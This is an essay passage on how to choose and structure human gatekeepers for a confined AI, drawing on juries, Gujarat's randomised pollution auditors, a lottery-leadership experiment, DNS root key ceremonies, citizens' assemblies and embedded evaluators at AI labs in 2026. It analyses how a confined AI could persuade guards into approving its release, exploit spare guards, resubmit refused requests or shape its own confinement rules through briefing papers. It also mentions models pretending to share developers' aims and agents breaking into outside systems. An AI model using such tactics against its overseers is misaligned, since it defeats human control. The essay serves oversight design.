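The court then excludes people who might be biased. A juror who knows the defendant or a witness has to step down. In the United States, judges and lawyers question the candidates, and each side may reject a limited number without giving a reason. Prosecutors used these rejections to keep black citizens off juries, until the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that they could not reject jurors because of race. A laboratory whose managers could reject any gatekeeper they disliked would soon lose the benefit of a random draw. Writing down the grounds for exclusion beforehand, such as owning shares in the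 company, would be safer.

During the trial, jurors may not discuss the case with outsiders or look things up for themselves. If there is a real danger that someone will tamper with the jury, English law allows a judge to try the case alone. This first happened in 2010, in a case about an armed robbery at Heathrow Airport. So even a legal system built on randomly chosen jurors may do without them when an interested party can reach them in private. A confined AI can always reach its gatekeeper in this way, because talking to the AI is part of the gatekeeper's job.

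Jurors also decide as a group. American criminal juries must be unanimous to convict, while an English judge may accept a verdict on which ten of the twelve jurors agree after long deliberation. Discussion lets jurors correct one another's mistakes, but it also means one persuaded member can win over the rest, as in a group of gatekeepers.

The biggest difference between serving on a jury and guarding an AI is that jurors hear two opposing sides. Barristers are professional persuaders, but jurors have help in resisting them, because another barrister attacks the first one's case and a judge keeps out improper evidence. A lone gatekeeper hears only the AI. A laboratory could appoint someone to argue against each important request. That person might well lose the argument, since the AI models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were more persuasive than coached champion debaters. The opponent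 would be most useful for finding facts that the AI had left out.

Juries also offer a rare comparison between laypeople and an expert who heard the same evidence. *The American Jury* (1966), by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, compares the jury's verdict in 3,576 criminal trials with the verdict the judge would have given. Judge and jury agreed in about 78% of trials. In 19% the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted, and in only 3% the jury convicted someone the judge would have acquitted. If approving an AI's request is like convicting, because both require proof, then the lay groups were harder to satisfy than the experts. But twelve people who must all agree are harder to satisfy than one person, whatever their training, and nobody knows which verdicts were right.

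### Auditors whom the factory could not choose

A lottery can also decide which expert gets which job. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. The factories chose the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average, or roughly $480, according to *Truth-telling by third-party auditors and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors probably reported some readings they had not taken.

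The researchers and the state regulator ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They randomly chose 240 to keep the old system. For the other 233, they drew the auditor by lot and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, the researchers also paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

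The table shows how many readings of airborne dust fell just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| System | Auditors' readings | Independent re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
| Lottery, central fund and re-checks | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the dust limit, but the re-checks found that 59% were breaking it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%. Factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

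Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the factories assigned to them by lottery, so the new system did not depend on finding more honest people. Working conditions seem to have mattered a great deal, as with the nurses who received improper orders by telephone.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much the lottery contributed. Auditors reported sharply more pollution when the pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. The lottery and the re-checks also depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would profit from a reputation for leniency even with re-checks, and without re-checks a factory could bribe whichever auditor it was assigned.

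*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to one of the project's funders, describes a second experiment that raised government inspections from two a year to four. Inspectors recorded more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly, perhaps because several steps still separated an inspection from any penalty. The report recommends that the regulator assign auditors at random every year.

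This was a lottery among qualified people. Each audit team had four members with degrees in relevant sciences, and the regulator had to recertify them every two years. The result therefore supports drawing from a vetted pool, but it is not evidence for drawing from the general public. The auditors also faced a different temptation from a gatekeeper's. They could measure the pollution, but the old system paid them to misreport it. A gatekeeper who came to believe the AI would be acting on a sincere belief, not lying.

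Random re-checks would still help a laboratory catch a careless or corrupt guard. If someone reviewed 20% of approvals, a guard who wrongly approved five requests would face a 67% chance that at least one was reviewed. A single disastrous mistake would have only a 20% chance of being reviewed, and a review after the release might be useless. In Gujarat, half of the re-checks took place more than ten days after the audit. A laboratory could sample routine approvals afterwards, but it would have to review every irreversible one in advance.

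### Whether luck makes people humbler

Supporters of lotteries also argue that people who owe a post to luck will think less highly of themselves. A gatekeeper who knew that the choice was partly luck might be more willing to follow the rules than one who had beaten a thousand candidates and might feel entitled to override them.

In *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (2020), Berger, Osterloh and colleagues tested a version of this idea on 864 students in Zurich. The students worked in groups of six and took a general knowledge quiz. In some groups the top scorer became leader, in others the researchers drew the leader by lot from all six members, and in the rest they drew from the three top scorers. The last method copied one that the University of Basel adopted in 1718 to stop powerful families from controlling the appointment of professors.

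Each leader then divided real money. The options ranged from giving everyone in the group about $23 to taking about $41 and leaving the others about $1 each. The table shows how many leaders chose either of the two most selfish splits. "Overconfident" leaders are those who overestimated their quiz scores.

| Method of choosing | All leaders | Overconfident leaders | Other leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
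| Top scorer | 15 of 48 (31%) | 11 of 28 (39%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Lot among the top three | 13 of 48 (27%) | 3 of 25 (12%) | 10 of 23 (43%) |
| Lot among all six | 14 of 48 (29%) | 6 of 17 (35%) | 8 of 31 (26%) |

Overconfident leaders behaved much better when the researchers had drawn them at random from the top three. Berger and colleagues conclude that partly random selection reduces hubris, which they define so that only overconfident people can show it. But the other leaders behaved worse under the same method, which cancelled out nearly all of the improvement. Across all leaders, the selection method made no clear difference.

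The partial lottery also selected less able leaders. Leaders drawn from the top three scorers had answered about three and a half more questions correctly than the rest of their groups, compared with almost seven more for top scorers who became leaders. A laboratory worried about overconfidence might do better to measure it directly and turn away candidates who greatly overrate themselves. The experiment also measured greed among students over about 45 minutes, and greed is a different weakness from giving in to an argument.

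Few organisations choose their leaders by lot today. Swiss campaigners proposed drawing federal judges by lot from a pool that experts had approved, but voters rejected the idea in 2021.

### Outsiders with keys to the internet's directory

The internet's root zone is the top level of the directory that computers use to find websites by name. It carries a digital signature that lets computers check that nobody has altered it. The signature ultimately depends on one secret key, and anyone who copied it could help pass off a false directory as the real one.

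ICANN, a nonprofit organisation, oversees the directory, and its affiliate PTI looks after the key. They keep it in devices that never connect to a network. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by a volunteer who attends the signings, explains that such a device can destroy the key if it detects tampering. The signings usually take place four times a year, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. (IANA is the name under which PTI does this work.)

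The operator's staff can't use the key alone. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside volunteers, called crypto officers, to take part each time. They must come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN, PTI or Verisign, a company that also helps run the root zone. Each officer has the key to a safe deposit box containing a card that helps activate the device. A staff member must use a second key to open the box, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024), and may not enter the safe room without a witness.

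Under IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, people volunteer, and the operator chooses among them when a place becomes free rather than drawing lots. The operator looks for integrity, sound judgement and a spread of countries and cultures, and runs background checks. Candidates must understand the naming system, but strong technical knowledge is not the main requirement. The volunteers get no salary, though they can claim travel costs and a stipend.

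So the operator chooses the people who watch it, a weakness that Gujarat's lottery removed. Publicity partly makes up for this. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists everyone who holds or has held a post, including one officer who has served since 2010. A persuader could study such people for years, so a laboratory that wanted unpredictable gatekeepers could not publish their names. Publicity does less harm at a signing, where the officers follow a script, check that everyone else does too, and don't have to judge whether a clever new request deserves approval.

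The three-of-seven rule makes it easy to assemble enough people. If each officer had a 20% chance of being unable to travel, all seven would be available only 21% of the time, but at least three would be 99.5% of the time.

The four spare people would be a danger if the guards talked to the AI. In the earlier example, the chance that all three independent guards gave in was 0.8%. If the AI could talk to seven such guards and needed to convince any three, its chance of success would be about 15%. A laboratory could bring the risk back down by drawing three of the seven by lot for each request and letting the AI talk only to them. It would also have to stop the AI from resubmitting a refused request until the draw produced three guards who agreed.

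### Citizens' assemblies and the rules a guard follows

Some reformers want randomly chosen citizens to help govern AI. In a citizens' assembly, organisers invite people at random, choose a group that resembles the population, and give it time to hear from experts and discuss a question. Ireland used one between 2016 and 2018 to consider its abortion law, and voters later approved a change the assembly had recommended. In 2024 the Belgian government asked 60 randomly chosen people to discuss the future of AI in Europe. Aviv Ovadya, who works on technology and democracy, has proposed that technology companies hand some of their most contested policy decisions to similar assemblies.

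An assembly of this kind sets policy rather than guarding an AI. It could decide how many useful outputs the public should give up to avoid one dangerous release, or whether a laboratory should ever connect a certain kind of system to the internet. These questions are partly about values. AI researchers have no special authority on how much danger other people should accept, and ordinary people would bear the consequences. Together, these points support a lottery much more strongly than any evidence that random people resist persuasion.

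Once the policy exists, somebody has to apply it while the AI argues for an exception. Members of an assembly get no practice at this. They work in public over several weekends with balanced information, and they change their minds when they hear good reasons, as the organisers hope. A lone guard who was equally open to persuasion in a private conversation with an AI would be easy to manipulate.

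What assembly members read can still persuade them. If a laboratory let its confined AI draft their briefing papers, the AI could influence the rules on its own confinement without speaking to a guard. Independent experts should therefore write the papers, and the laboratory should identify and check anything the AI contributes.

### Evaluators inside AI companies in 2026

After their agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, AI companies began inviting outsiders in. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In October, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, about the same access as its own staff. They received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede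 a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic may remove information only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Less trusted evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them.

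Anthropic chose all these evaluators itself. It also chose the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, and that Anthropic was discussing trials in which nonprofits would use their own money. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture's position resembles that of the auditors under Gujarat's old system, who needed to keep their clients happy, though nobody has shown that Accenture has softened a finding.

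According to Infobae, Anthropic compared its scheme to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison leaves out the most important difference here, which is who chooses the examiners. American banks must pay fees towards their supervision, but the regulator decides which examiners to send, whereas Anthropic decides whom to let in. A company with that power can probably choose a more agreeable evaluator next time.

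OpenAI also chose its own assessors, signing agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo was to place six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

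Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the company had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and even an outsider with full access to the building learns much less if employees keep quiet.

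The White House accord of 29 September extended the general idea to Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, which signed it along with Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary and leaves each company to find its own auditor. CNBC reported in October that nobody had settled how to pay for the audits or how much access the auditors would get.

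A government could go further by certifying evaluators, charging all the laboratories a fee, and assigning an evaluator to each laboratory by lot. This would resemble the arrangement that worked in Gujarat, but it would need far more evaluators. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, whereas a single evaluator, METR, already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. The pool could not easily include laypeople, because Anthropic expects evaluators to notice when a test has failed, for example because a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. Specialists told NPR that even they struggle to predict from tests how a model will behave elsewhere.

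An embedded evaluator such as METR can tell the public that Anthropic gave an agent too much access, but the right to publish doesn't let it refuse that access. A laboratory could make the evaluator a second guard by requiring its agreement before giving an AI more access. The evaluator would then need protection from the AI's arguments as well as independence from the company. It might slowly lose both if it had an office in the building and months of access to the model.
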